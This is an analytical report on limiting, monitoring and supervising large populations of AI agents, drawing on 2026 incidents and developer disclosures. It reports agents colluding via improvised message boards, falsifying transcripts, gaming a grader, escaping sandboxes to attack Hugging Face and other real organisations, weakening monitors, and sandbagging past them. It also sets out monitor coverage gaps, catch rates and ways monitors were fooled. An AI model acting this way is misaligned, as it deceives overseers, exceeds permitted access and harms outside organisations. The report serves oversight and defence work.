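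Cotra, speaking for herself rather than METR, drew the most alarming conclusion. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or looked up answers, to a full AI takeover, which she thought would begin with agents taking over the AI company. She thought another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness might lead agents to maintain a hidden rogue deployment, METR's term for agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. She expected agents to be capable of this within about six months, by late February 2027. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer models into the group. She also feared that July's warning might be the last clear one, because later groups could hide their actions better.

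Platformer reported that her account helped restart a debate about whether lawmakers should speed up work on ways to pace AI development. It also quoted Mowshowitz, who thought readers would have dismissed the events as "too on the nose" in fiction.

Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, with no scale to check it against. Her forecast is also about what agents will be able to do, not what they will try to do. The July agents were trying to pass a test and seldom tried to fool people. OpenAI had started all their runs, and the agents had no evident plan to keep going once those runs ended. To set up a rogue deployment, agents would need a reason to survive and to hide from people, and the transcripts contain little evidence of either. The evidence for the rest of her argument is much stronger, since the agents had already shown that they could recruit others, hand work on and falsify records.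 Cotra thought they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a grader.

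## Limiting what each agent can reach

OpenAI's agents could organise in July because their sandboxes shared a service, and they could attack Hugging Face because they had found credentials and a route to the internet. A developer determines most of what an agent can reach, deliberately or by default, before the agent starts work.

Limits on what an agent can reach don't depend on its good behaviour. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of login credentials, which an agent can't leak by mistake, by choice or because an attacker tricked it if they never enter the sandbox. But limits also make agents less useful, and developers have been loosening them. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

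### Identity

A person who runs one agent can let it use their own account, because the logs show whose agent it was and that person knows what they asked it to do. If they run a thousand agents from that account, an administrator can't tell from the logs which one deleted a file, and can't cut off one agent without cutting off the rest.

Every agent and subagent therefore needs its own identity. The record attached to that identity would list the agent's task, its model version, the agent that started it and the person responsible, so that an investigator could trace any subagent back to a human. The software that starts the agent should issue the identity, because an agent that can change its own identity can hide behind a false one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and found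 a fairly simple way to make an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program.

In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product for office work, each session gets a temporary credential with fewer permissions than the user has. An administrator can revoke this credential without locking out the user. Anthropic now also requires its internal services to verify one another's identity before they communicate, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic hasn't decided whether an agent should have its own identity or use its user's, but suspects the answer is a mix of the two. With a large population of agents, a mix looks necessary, because people need to know both which agent acted and who is responsible for the action.

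Naming that person is harder when several companies are involved. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a "many hands" problem in the EU's AI Act, which divides duties among the company that makes a model, the one that builds a system around it and the one that uses it. A developer running its own agents plays all three roles, so it has little excuse for not naming someone. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. An organisation can use its own identity scheme internally, but agents that deal with outside parties need a shared one.

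### Tools, credentials and data

An agent limited to the tools, credentials and data its task requires has to ask for anything more. One attentive user can in theory review one agent's requests, but users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of its requests to act and paid less attention to each as the requests piled up. If a million agents each made one request a day, and each request took two minutes to consider, the developer would need more than 4,000 full-time reviewers.

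Developers therefore have to use rules to settle most requests. Google has described a policy engine, software that checks each proposed action against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. Developers can send the remaining requests to a person outside the team of agents that made them. An extra permission should cover one task and then expire, and a subagent shouldn't have more permissions than the agent that started it.

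Tight permissions also help when an agent has no reason to suspect anything. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude routine-looking instructions that included a harmful one. Claude sent login credentials outside the company in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that, because the instructions came from Claude's own user, only limits on the files Claude could open and the traffic it could send would have stopped the leak.

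Now suppose a developer assigns 1,000 agents to look for a cheaper way to train small models. It might divide them into these roles, with illustrative numbers:

| Role | Agents | Can read | Can change | Chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | 10 | Plans and results | The task list | None |
| Readers | 200 | Public web pages and papers | Summaries in a fixed format | None |
| Experimenters | 700 | Project code, test data and summaries | Code in their own sandboxes | 8 chip-hours a day each |
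| Reviewers | 80 | Proposed code and results | Approvals | None |
| Releasers | 10 | Approved changes | The project's main code | None |

None of these agents needs access to customer data, the weights of its own model, or the code of the monitoring systems. No agent can both write and approve the same change, and none can read both the web and the project's code.

Each role looks safe by itself, but agents that communicate can combine their permissions. In each of the 140,000 possible pairs of a reader and an experimenter, one agent has private code and the other has a connection to the outside. If the two can exchange ordinary text, private code can get out, and instructions planted on a web page can reach and influence an agent that runs programs. A security team that checked the agents one at a time would pass all 1,000, so it has to work out what each connected group could do together,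 which is everything that any member can do if the agents communicate freely.

The fixed format reduces this danger because it leaves little room for hidden instructions or stolen code. Anthropic recommends a similar approach, in which subagents read untrusted material and return structured facts. It also warns that other agents may trust those facts too much because they came from a fellow agent.

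Granting requests for extra permissions can undo the arrangement. If an experimenter asks for web access to look up an error message, granting this harmless-sounding request would give one agent both private code and an outside connection. The developer can have a reader look up the message instead. This takes longer, and somebody has to resist making an exception.

### Sandboxes and network limits

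When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84% because the agent could work inside it largely without asking. A well-chosen boundary can replace a lot of supervision.

Network rules, which restrict what can leave a sandbox, often list approved addresses. Anthropic used to treat such a list as a record of safe destinations, until an outsider showed that Claude could send a user's files to a stranger through a listed address, even with the sandbox working as designed. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there. This also applies to ordinary websites, since an agent that can open a page can often fill in its forms. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. All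 were incomplete, and the department processed none.

Developers don't apply these limits to all their own agents. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, but Charnock and colleagues note that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. OpenAI requires isolation for any work that runs code from a model or another untrusted source. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Some of this access is hard to avoid, since an agent that repairs a live system has to reach it. But the agents with the loosest limits may therefore be able to do the most damage.

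Isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. Cowork originally ran Claude inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the user's own. Customers' security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't track what happened inside it.

An operator can check the settings of one sandbox by hand. If each sandbox has a 0.1% chance of being set up wrongly, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 are all correct is about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Among a million, about 1,000 would be wrong. A developer can avoid scattered mistakes by making every sandbox from one template, but then a single mistake in the template affects them all. Having a separate program test each sandbox before the agent starts can reduce both risks. For example, the program could try to reach the internet and check that the attempt fails. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the configuration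 before every evaluation.

### The test incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations during hacking tests from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several AI developers. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

| Developer | When | Scale | Consequences |
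|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From January 2026; found in July and August | Four incidents in seven test runs | One model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data; another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems |
| Google | May 2026; made public in September | Three companies | Google said the model did no damage |
| Meta | Made public in early August 2026 | One company | The model changed the company's internal systems, according to an unnamed source |

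Anthropic found three of its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins, so someone who read 500 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was first able to reach hadn't noticed anything. The first review missed the group of transcripts that contained the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

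Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026), and Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* is the source for the changes to the other company's systems. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google learned of its incidents in late July but disclosed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked. A Google vice-president said the model had "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's systems, though by then it had already broken in.

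These cases are weaker evidence that misconfiguration is common than the number of developers suggests, because one supplier's fault exposed models from all four competing developers. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular described Meta's case as the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. It told reporters much the same about Google's case, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in Irregular's tests. The cases mainly show the risk of shared services. Anthropic's review of its own recent internal tests is better evidence that such mistakes are ordinary. It found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

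The open connection was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the prompts had told the models they had no internet access. It later withdrew that judgement after closer study, concluding that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and reckless in pursuing their task. But it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

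Agents can also have too much access when their settings are exactly as intended. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for two of its hacking tests. In 122 attempts, it found 19 cases where agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people. As far as the institute knows, nobody came to harm.

In a letter about the Meta incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and urged federal containment requirements for such tests. A legal requirement could make developers check more carefully, but among a million sandboxes some would still be misconfigured. So developers need a second barrier, and Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single barrier for these tests.

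### Channels between agents

The number of possible channels grows much faster than the number of agents. If all 1,000 agents in the research project could message one another, there would be 499,500 channels, one for each pair. If the developer divided them into 100 teams of ten and let only team leaders message each other across teams, there would be 9,450, or about 2% as many. The developer could then log and search the messages more easily, and a false belief or malicious instruction would have to get past a leader before it reached another team.

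Limiting what each agent can reach makes the work slower and sometimes worse. Without something like the forum that Anthropic's nine research agents shared, small teams will repeat more of one another's experiments. The limits also make it harder to put one agent in charge of the whole result, which was the best remedy in the sepsis experiment. As a compromise, the project could set up a shared board where agents post only the idea they tried, the result and a link to the code. Agents would avoid much of the repetition but couldn't easily use the board to recruit one another for something else.

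A developer can close only the channels it knows about. Willison quotes Matthew Green, who compared the messages that OpenAI's agents left in a shared store of software to a computer worm, which spreads from one infected machine to the next. Other OpenAI agents, whose access to the web was supposedly controlled, spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis.

Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a possible channel between them, even if nobody intended it. A shared software store is just a convenience when there is only one agent, but with 700 experimenters it should be read-only, with a separate process to update it, or each sandbox should have its own copy and discard it afterwards. Separate copies take up more storage and make sandboxes slower to start, which is presumably why developers share the store.

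### Computing power

Computing power needs its own limits because an agent with spare chips could start more agents. An operator of one agent can cap its time and tokens, but in a population, a cap on each agent does little good if agents can start subagents with fresh budgets. Subagents should therefore draw on the budget of the agent that started them. In the research project, the 700 experimenters would share 5,600 chip-hours a day however many subagents they used.

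The software that assigns work to the chips should keep the account of their use, out of the coordinators' reach. The developer can then compare that account with a separate measurement of how busy the chips are, and trace any difference to a registered agent and a responsible person. Small differences matter more than in ordinary bookkeeping, because an error of 1% could hide 23,000 agents on the hardware in the earlier illustration, which could run 2.3 million copies at human speed. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power.

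Even a perfect account covers only the developer's own chips. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents also used computing power at Modal, a cloud company, because a Modal customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet. To prevent this, a developer has to limit agents' network access and keep payment details and cloud accounts away from agents that don't need them.

### The weights

Someone who steals a model's weights and has enough chips can start a new population of agents that the developer can't watch, update or switch off. While a model is unused, its developer can keep the weights in a few well-guarded places. But to run a million agents, the developer has to load the weights onto many machines, and people and software need some access to keep those machines working.

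Most agents don't need access to the model's weights. The weights can stay on the machines that run the model while the agent's tools run in a sandbox elsewhere, with only text passing between them. The difficult cases are agents that help build and maintain the systems for training and running models. Charnock and colleagues list weights among the assets a developer's internal agents may be able to reach.

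In April 2026, Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also reduced the number of people and automated systems with standing access to model weights. It made these changes after concluding that Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and that older methods of controlling access were inadequate for the scale of its agent use.

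The size of the weights gives some protection, as long as the developer limits the total data that all the agents can send out. A model with 10 trillion parameters, like the one Dean imagined, would fill about 10 terabytes at one byte per parameter. If the developer instead limited each agent to 10 megabytes a day, about the size of a few photographs, a single agent would need nearly 3,000 years to send out the whole model, but a million agents working together could do it in a day.

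People can also misuse a model without stealing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic learned of it only when an outsider sent a tip. Anthropic was then able to contain the problem within 90 minutes because the model was still running on machines it controlled.

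## Monitoring what the agents do

Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outsider's tip. To find misuse or misbehaviour without such tips, a developer has to watch what its agents do, but a large population of agents writes far more than people could read. Developers therefore rely on monitors, which are automated systems, many of them AI models, that read the agents' activity and flag whatever looks suspect.

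A monitor can fail because it doesn't cover the activity, because it covers harmful activity but doesn't flag it, or because the record it is given is wrong. Developers tend to publish figures for one of these failures at a time, so a monitor with a good published figure can still do badly on the others.

### From record to flag

Monitoring starts with a record of what an agent does. The software that runs the agent saves a transcript of its instructions, its chain of thought, the commands it gives to tools and the results it gets back. Other systems separately log details such as which machines exchanged data and which credentials they used.

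The developer then has to decide which monitor reads what. Usually a monitor that costs little to run reads nearly everything and passes suspicious activity to a stronger one. The developer can also assign monitors based on the agent's job, so that an agent with access to the training systems gets a strong monitor from the start. The monitor scores each stretch of activity for how likely or serious the harm seems, and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also causes more false alarms.

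OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29, 2026, describes a monitoring pipeline with four automated layers, followed by a human response. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in the numbers a model computes as it works. The probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company designed them to catch as much as possible, even if that means some false alarms.

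The layer above the probes is an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate a test. If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent identifies the intended task, reconstructs the events, and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. The fourth layer is a further automated investigation.

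OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. If the probes can't recognise a certain kind of harmful act and agents commit it 45 times, there is a 90% chance that at least one case reaches the reviewer (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). The sample is a good way to discover harmful acts that the probes miss repeatedly, but it would probably miss one that happened only once.

Training runs on the most capable models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which would presumably flag so much of this work that most of it would reach the reviewer anyway. The reviewer checks these agents at the end of each turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The company also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern.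 Even if it meets both targets, an hour could pass between a harmful act and the alert, enough time for an agent working at ten times human speed to do more than a person's full day of work.

### Why the strongest monitor doesn't read everything

A monitor the same size as the agent's model needs about as much arithmetic to read a transcript as the agent needed to produce it. Reading every transcript in full once would therefore roughly double the arithmetic, although chips can process finished text more efficiently than they can generate it.

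Checking an agent while it works can take far more computation than checking it once at the end. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript. A monitor that reads the finished transcript once processes 100,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole transcript after every step processes about 5 million. The second monitor can avoid most of the rereading by keeping its working memory between steps, but that takes up space on the chips for as long as the agent runs.

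OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's layered monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. In the earlier illustration, a 20% overhead would cut the number of copies from 2.3 million to about 1.9 million.

Close investigation is much more expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in computing credits on AI agents that analysed some 1,300 transcripts from July, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, reading a million transcripts a day would cost $300 million a day. The July transcripts were unusually long, and the investigators wanted to know much more than whether to raise an alarm. Still, the cost explains why developers save their most thorough monitors for the activity they consider riskiest. Charnock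 and colleagues warn that the rules for choosing a monitor can send risky activity to a weak one by mistake.

The strongest monitor available may be a copy of the model it has to watch. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, some of which came from other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code under an innocent description. The first reader's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious. A second reader thought the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

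### Coverage

Coverage is the share of agent activity that is monitored. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored, but it comes from a page about internal coding agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on that test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is less precise about coverage before the attack, stating that monitors ran on many of the company's most advanced training runs and on a "significant majority" of internal coding work. A developer can thus report nearly full coverage of one kind of work while another has none. Charnock and colleagues add that developers don't disclose what share of all their internal agent activity they monitor.

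Even if the 0.1% figure is accurate, 1,000 of every million transcripts go unread. These are probably not a random sample, because gaps in monitoring tend to appear where the work is new or unusual, which is also where a developer knows least about how its agents behave.

In March, METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code and missed all calls to subagents. Anthropic fixed the subagent problem within 24 hours. Missing subagents is a serious gap when monitoring a population of agents, because an agent that starts ten subagents produces 11 transcripts, and the monitor reads only one of them. Coverage would have fallen as agents delegated more of their work, even with no change to the monitor.

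OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring since July. In August, it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more powerful GPT-6 Astra, it required monitoring of all tool use. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by late October the system covered all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with models at Astra's level or above. For other models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it covered "most workloads". The research model behind the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it seems to belong in this last group, where coverage is incomplete. OpenAI's goal, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, is to cover every workload in which a model has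 tools.

### Catch rate

A monitor's catch rate is the share of harmful behaviour it flags within the activity it covers. Charnock and colleagues cite catch rates above 80% from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, but they don't describe the test that produced them. Readers can't tell much from these rates without knowing which behaviours Anthropic tested and how hard the model tried to hide them.

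Another Anthropic test in the same report, which Charnock and colleagues do describe, shows how much the results depend on the conditions. Anthropic tested its training monitor on known ways of cheating, and the monitor reliably detected about 90% of them. Anthropic then had a model rewrite the cheats repeatedly, reading the monitor's reasoning between attempts, and about 40% of them fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic concluded that the monitor could withstand one attempt at concealment but not repeated ones, and considered the second test unrealistically harsh.

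An agent will seldom get to read the monitor's reasoning, so Anthropic has a point. But a population of agents can make many attempts even if each agent makes only one. If the agents can tell which attempts went unnoticed, they can tell each other about those attempts, as the July agents shared what they learned about the grader.

METR's review of Anthropic was less reassuring about deliberate attacks. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that a researcher playing a misbehaving agent disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Some simple tricks worked reliably even when the monitor had been warned about them. But the researcher planned the attacks in private notes. METR judged that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read those notes, and that current models would therefore find such attacks very hard. Agents that can edit a monitor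 can also weaken it without fooling it. In October, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had twice weakened monitoring systems during other work, after taking standard coding instructions as permission.

METR also found that monitors caught an average of 80% of bad behaviour when they could see an agent's reasoning, up from 52% when they could not. Anthropic's 80% figure comes from a different test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

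OpenAI's strongest claim is that its new system, when run on a simulation of the July attack, could have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandboxes, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used its investigation of the attack to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the simulation was not a fully independent test. A new case in September is better evidence. An agent reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. Still, one success can't show how often the monitors catch such behaviour, and the cases they miss go unreported.

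### Completeness of the records

A monitor can only judge activity that was recorded. Wijk and colleagues estimated that their transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the July message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be five or six percentage points higher or lower. Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' computing environments reset, and some transcripts seem to end too early.

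Agents had falsified roughly 7% of the transcripts, meaning that at least one recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. The share of individual actions that were altered was far smaller. The investigators looked for subtler tampering and found none, but acknowledged that a sufficiently ambitious attempt might leave no trace in a transcript.

The transcripts also didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them before they could tell which agents had influenced others. The agents exchanged some information through other services, and the copy of the message board didn't include it. OpenAI made that copy on July 20, the day after agents gained administrator access to part of its systems. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

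As with computing power, a developer can keep the records out of the agents' reach and compare them with an independent source. If the transcript shows one command and a sensor on the machine records another, something is wrong, whatever intentions the agent states in the transcript. OpenAI is adding such sensors to its research machines, though to detect suspicious behaviour in general.

If harm is spread evenly across the agents' activity, the share that monitors flag is their coverage times the completeness of the records times the catch rate. For example, if monitors cover 99.9% of activity, the records contain 90% of what happened, and the monitors flag 80% of the harm in those records, they flag about 72% of all harm (0.999 × 0.9 × 0.8). If any of the three is zero, as coverage was on July's hacking test, the monitors flag nothing.

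### False alarms in a large population

Suppose a developer's agents produce a million transcripts a day, of which 100 contain something harmful. The monitor flags 80% of the harmful transcripts and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless transcripts | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

Even with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 7% of the flags are real, because harmless transcripts are so much more common than harmful ones. A reviewer has to check more than 13 flagged transcripts, on average, to find one that is harmful, and the monitor misses another 20 harmful ones every day.

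If the developer cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01%, only 100 false flags remain, and almost half of all flags are real. Alternatively, it can have a stronger monitor examine the 1,080 flagged transcripts. If that monitor dismisses 95% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the real ones, 50 false flags and 72 real ones remain. This takes little compute because the stronger monitor reads only about 0.1% of the day's transcripts. But the pipeline now misses 28 harmful transcripts instead of 20, and each further filter will probably lose a few more. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has said it sometimes updates its filters without checking how many real cases they lose.

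An average catch rate can also be misleading. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each harmful act, an agent has a 20% chance of escaping detection once and a 0.8% chance of escaping it three times in a row. But a monitor that always catches four kinds of harm and never catches a fifth also averages 80% across the five kinds, and agents could commit the fifth kind every day for a year without being caught.

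Developers can't easily measure the catch rate on real activity, because they don't know what they missed. An auditor reading unflagged transcripts at random from the million would have to read about 50,000 to find one of the 20 harmful cases. Developers therefore rely largely on planted or recorded cases for tests. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors) and audits of current traffic.

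### What no single transcript contains

In a large population, some warning signs appear only when agents are compared, such as many of them changing their behaviour at once. Suppose each of 30,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance in any hour of trying a particular unfamiliar service for an innocent reason. About 30 will do so in a typical hour, and random variation will seldom take the number above 50. If 150 try it in one hour, they probably have a common cause, even if each transcript looks harmless. That cause could be innocent, such as a faulty update that sends them all looking for a replacement. A developer would have to study past variation before choosing how many agents should trigger an alarm.

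Another sign is communication between agents that shouldn't be in contact. The limits in the previous section make this easier to notice. If only team leaders may write to other teams, any other message between teams is suspicious regardless of its content.

Monitoring also has to track who sent each message. In July, an agent that had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems reversed that decision when another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. A monitor that read only the first agent's transcript might mistake the message for permission from someone entitled to give it.

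The hardest case is harmful work divided into parts that are each harmless. A running total of the data sent out by all agents would expose a million agents that each sent out a small piece of the model's weights. Totals help less when agents divide up reasoning, such as the design of an attack. A monitor would have to read related tasks together, but there are far too many possible groups of tasks to check them all. It could start with agents that have a common parent, share files or exchange messages, but it would miss agents that cooperate through an unknown channel.

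OpenAI has reported some monitoring of this kind. After the attack, it counted certain behaviours at different stages of training and found that serious unauthorised communication had increased, as had attempts to probe the surrounding systems. Counting all unauthorised communication together would not have revealed the increase in serious cases, because the overall rate had stayed roughly constant. If OpenAI had made these counts during training, it might have had weeks of warning.

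OpenAI is also adding detectors for unusual network traffic volumes, unusual behaviour on its machines and misuse of credentials. These can pick up the effects of a group of agents without reading any transcripts. A credentials alert led OpenAI to the agents on July 19. However, the monitoring plans it published in August don't mention a live system that compares agents with one another or adds up what their separate tasks achieve. No developer appears to have clearly reported running such a system.

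OpenAI had already missed some signs in how its agents behaved as a population. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board. On July 4, heavy use by agents caused an outage in a shared service. The people who handled the outage removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and wiped the message board, but those in charge didn't know about the board or what it meant. The tests resumed, and within days the agents had built another board.

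### How long chain of thought will stay informative

Much of what monitors can now detect depends on agents writing down their reasoning, as the July agents did. Chain of thought is useful to a monitor as long as a model needs it for difficult work and doesn't tailor it to the reader. Both conditions show signs of weakening.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) studied two measures that bear on whether a model can be monitored through its chain of thought. The first is how capable the model is without one, since a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down leaves nothing to read. The second is how well the model can control what it writes there. Models that are better at predicting text during initial training also reason better without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also improve this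 ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. These are all ordinary ways to build a better model. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as developers scale them up.

Astra fits this pattern. Charnock and colleagues report that it is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when it uses one. When OpenAI prompted Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, it could do so in ways that escaped even monitors designed to catch deliberate underperformance. The result provides little evidence about whether Astra would do this without being asked.

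Developers can also make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring by accident. A technical error at Anthropic made rewards in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes depend partly on the model's private reasoning. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns a reward, whether or not it behaves better. Training a model to avoid a monitor's flags carries the same risk, because the model may stop mentioning what it is doing. Anthropic says it doesn't train against its reinforcement learning monitor, so it has to correct flagged behaviour some other way, which may be slower.

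Nobody has given a date by which chain of thought will stop being useful for monitoring, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't support one. Its usefulness could decline gradually, in which case a developer would notice only by repeating the same tests on each new model. It could also decline abruptly if developers adopt an architecture that lets models do most of their reasoning in numbers that people can't read. If METR's figures applied to the example above, losing access to the models' reasoning would raise the number of harmful transcripts missed each day from 20 to 48.

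Activation probes would still work on such a model in principle, though developers would have to retrain and retest them. Records of commands, network traffic and the behaviour of whole groups of agents don't depend on what agents write about themselves. These records are weaker evidence of what an agent intends, but they are harder for the agent to control.

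## Supervising agents that work faster than people

When a monitor flags an agent, a person usually has to decide what to do about it, and people don't read or think any faster as the number of agents grows. If 30,000 agents, as many as Anthropic had on one internal platform in August, each wrote 50 tokens a second without a pause, they would produce about 130 billion tokens a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours covers about 160,000 tokens, so reading everything would take about 810,000 people, and reading a random 0.01% would take about 81.

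Real agents spend some time waiting, so they write less than this. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and few people could keep it up all day with code. If an agent makes a decision about every 80 seconds, as Anthropic's August figures suggest, a person who checked only the decisions, at 30 seconds each, would still need nine hours a day to check one agent.

Delay is a separate problem. In the 15 minutes a person might take to review an action, an agent working at 10 to 100 times human speed could do 2.5 to 25 hours of human work. The developer loses that work if the agent waits for the review, but an agent that carries on may have built a good deal on top of a mistake by the time the reviewer objects.

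A developer has several ways to respond, and will probably have to combine them.

| Method | What it catches | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before risky actions | Harm that a person can recognise in a proposed action, before it happens | Many reviewers, and agents that stand idle | Tired reviewers approve by habit; a harmful plan may consist of harmless steps |
| Random sampling | Common problems, including unexpected ones | A fixed number of readers | Readers almost never see a rare act |
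| Review after the fact | Problems that show only in finished work or across many tasks | Storage and analysis | The harm has already happened, and records may be missing |
| Slowing agents at chosen points | Problems that people need time to recognise | Lost speed at those points | Staff make exceptions, or nobody uses the extra time |
| Supervision by other AI systems | Suspicious activity at almost any volume | Computing power | Supervisors may share the agents' blind spots |

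### Approval before risky actions

Suppose an agent needs one 15-minute approval for every eight hours' worth of human work it does. At ten times human speed, it works for 48 minutes, waits for 15, and ends up 7.6 times as fast as a person. At 100 times human speed, it works for less than five minutes between waits and ends up only 24 times as fast. Under this rule, no agent could exceed 32 times human speed overall, however fast it works between approvals. With 30,000 agents at ten times human speed, about 7,100 reviewers would have to be on duty day and night. At 100 times human speed, about 22,700 would.

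Because agents work faster than people can review their actions, developers have to reserve human approval for a small number of them, such as deleting shared data or releasing code. Someone has to write the rule that selects those actions, and the reviewer has to be able to tell a good action from a bad one. In July, one of OpenAI's agents disguised a malicious code change, and a reviewer who read only the description would probably have approved it.

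### Sampling and review after the fact

Random sampling needs far fewer people, but it works only for behaviour that agents repeat often. If readers saw a random 0.01% of transcripts, agents would have to commit a given kind of act about 23,000 times before readers had a 90% chance of seeing it. Sampling is also a slow way to find what monitors miss. If transcripts average 13,000 tokens, the 81 readers could read 1,000 a day. If monitors miss 20 harmful transcripts in every million, as in the earlier example, the readers would find one about every 50 days.

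A developer can sample risky work more heavily only if it knows which work is risky. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security writer's commentary, one of Anthropic's AI monitors read 25% of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

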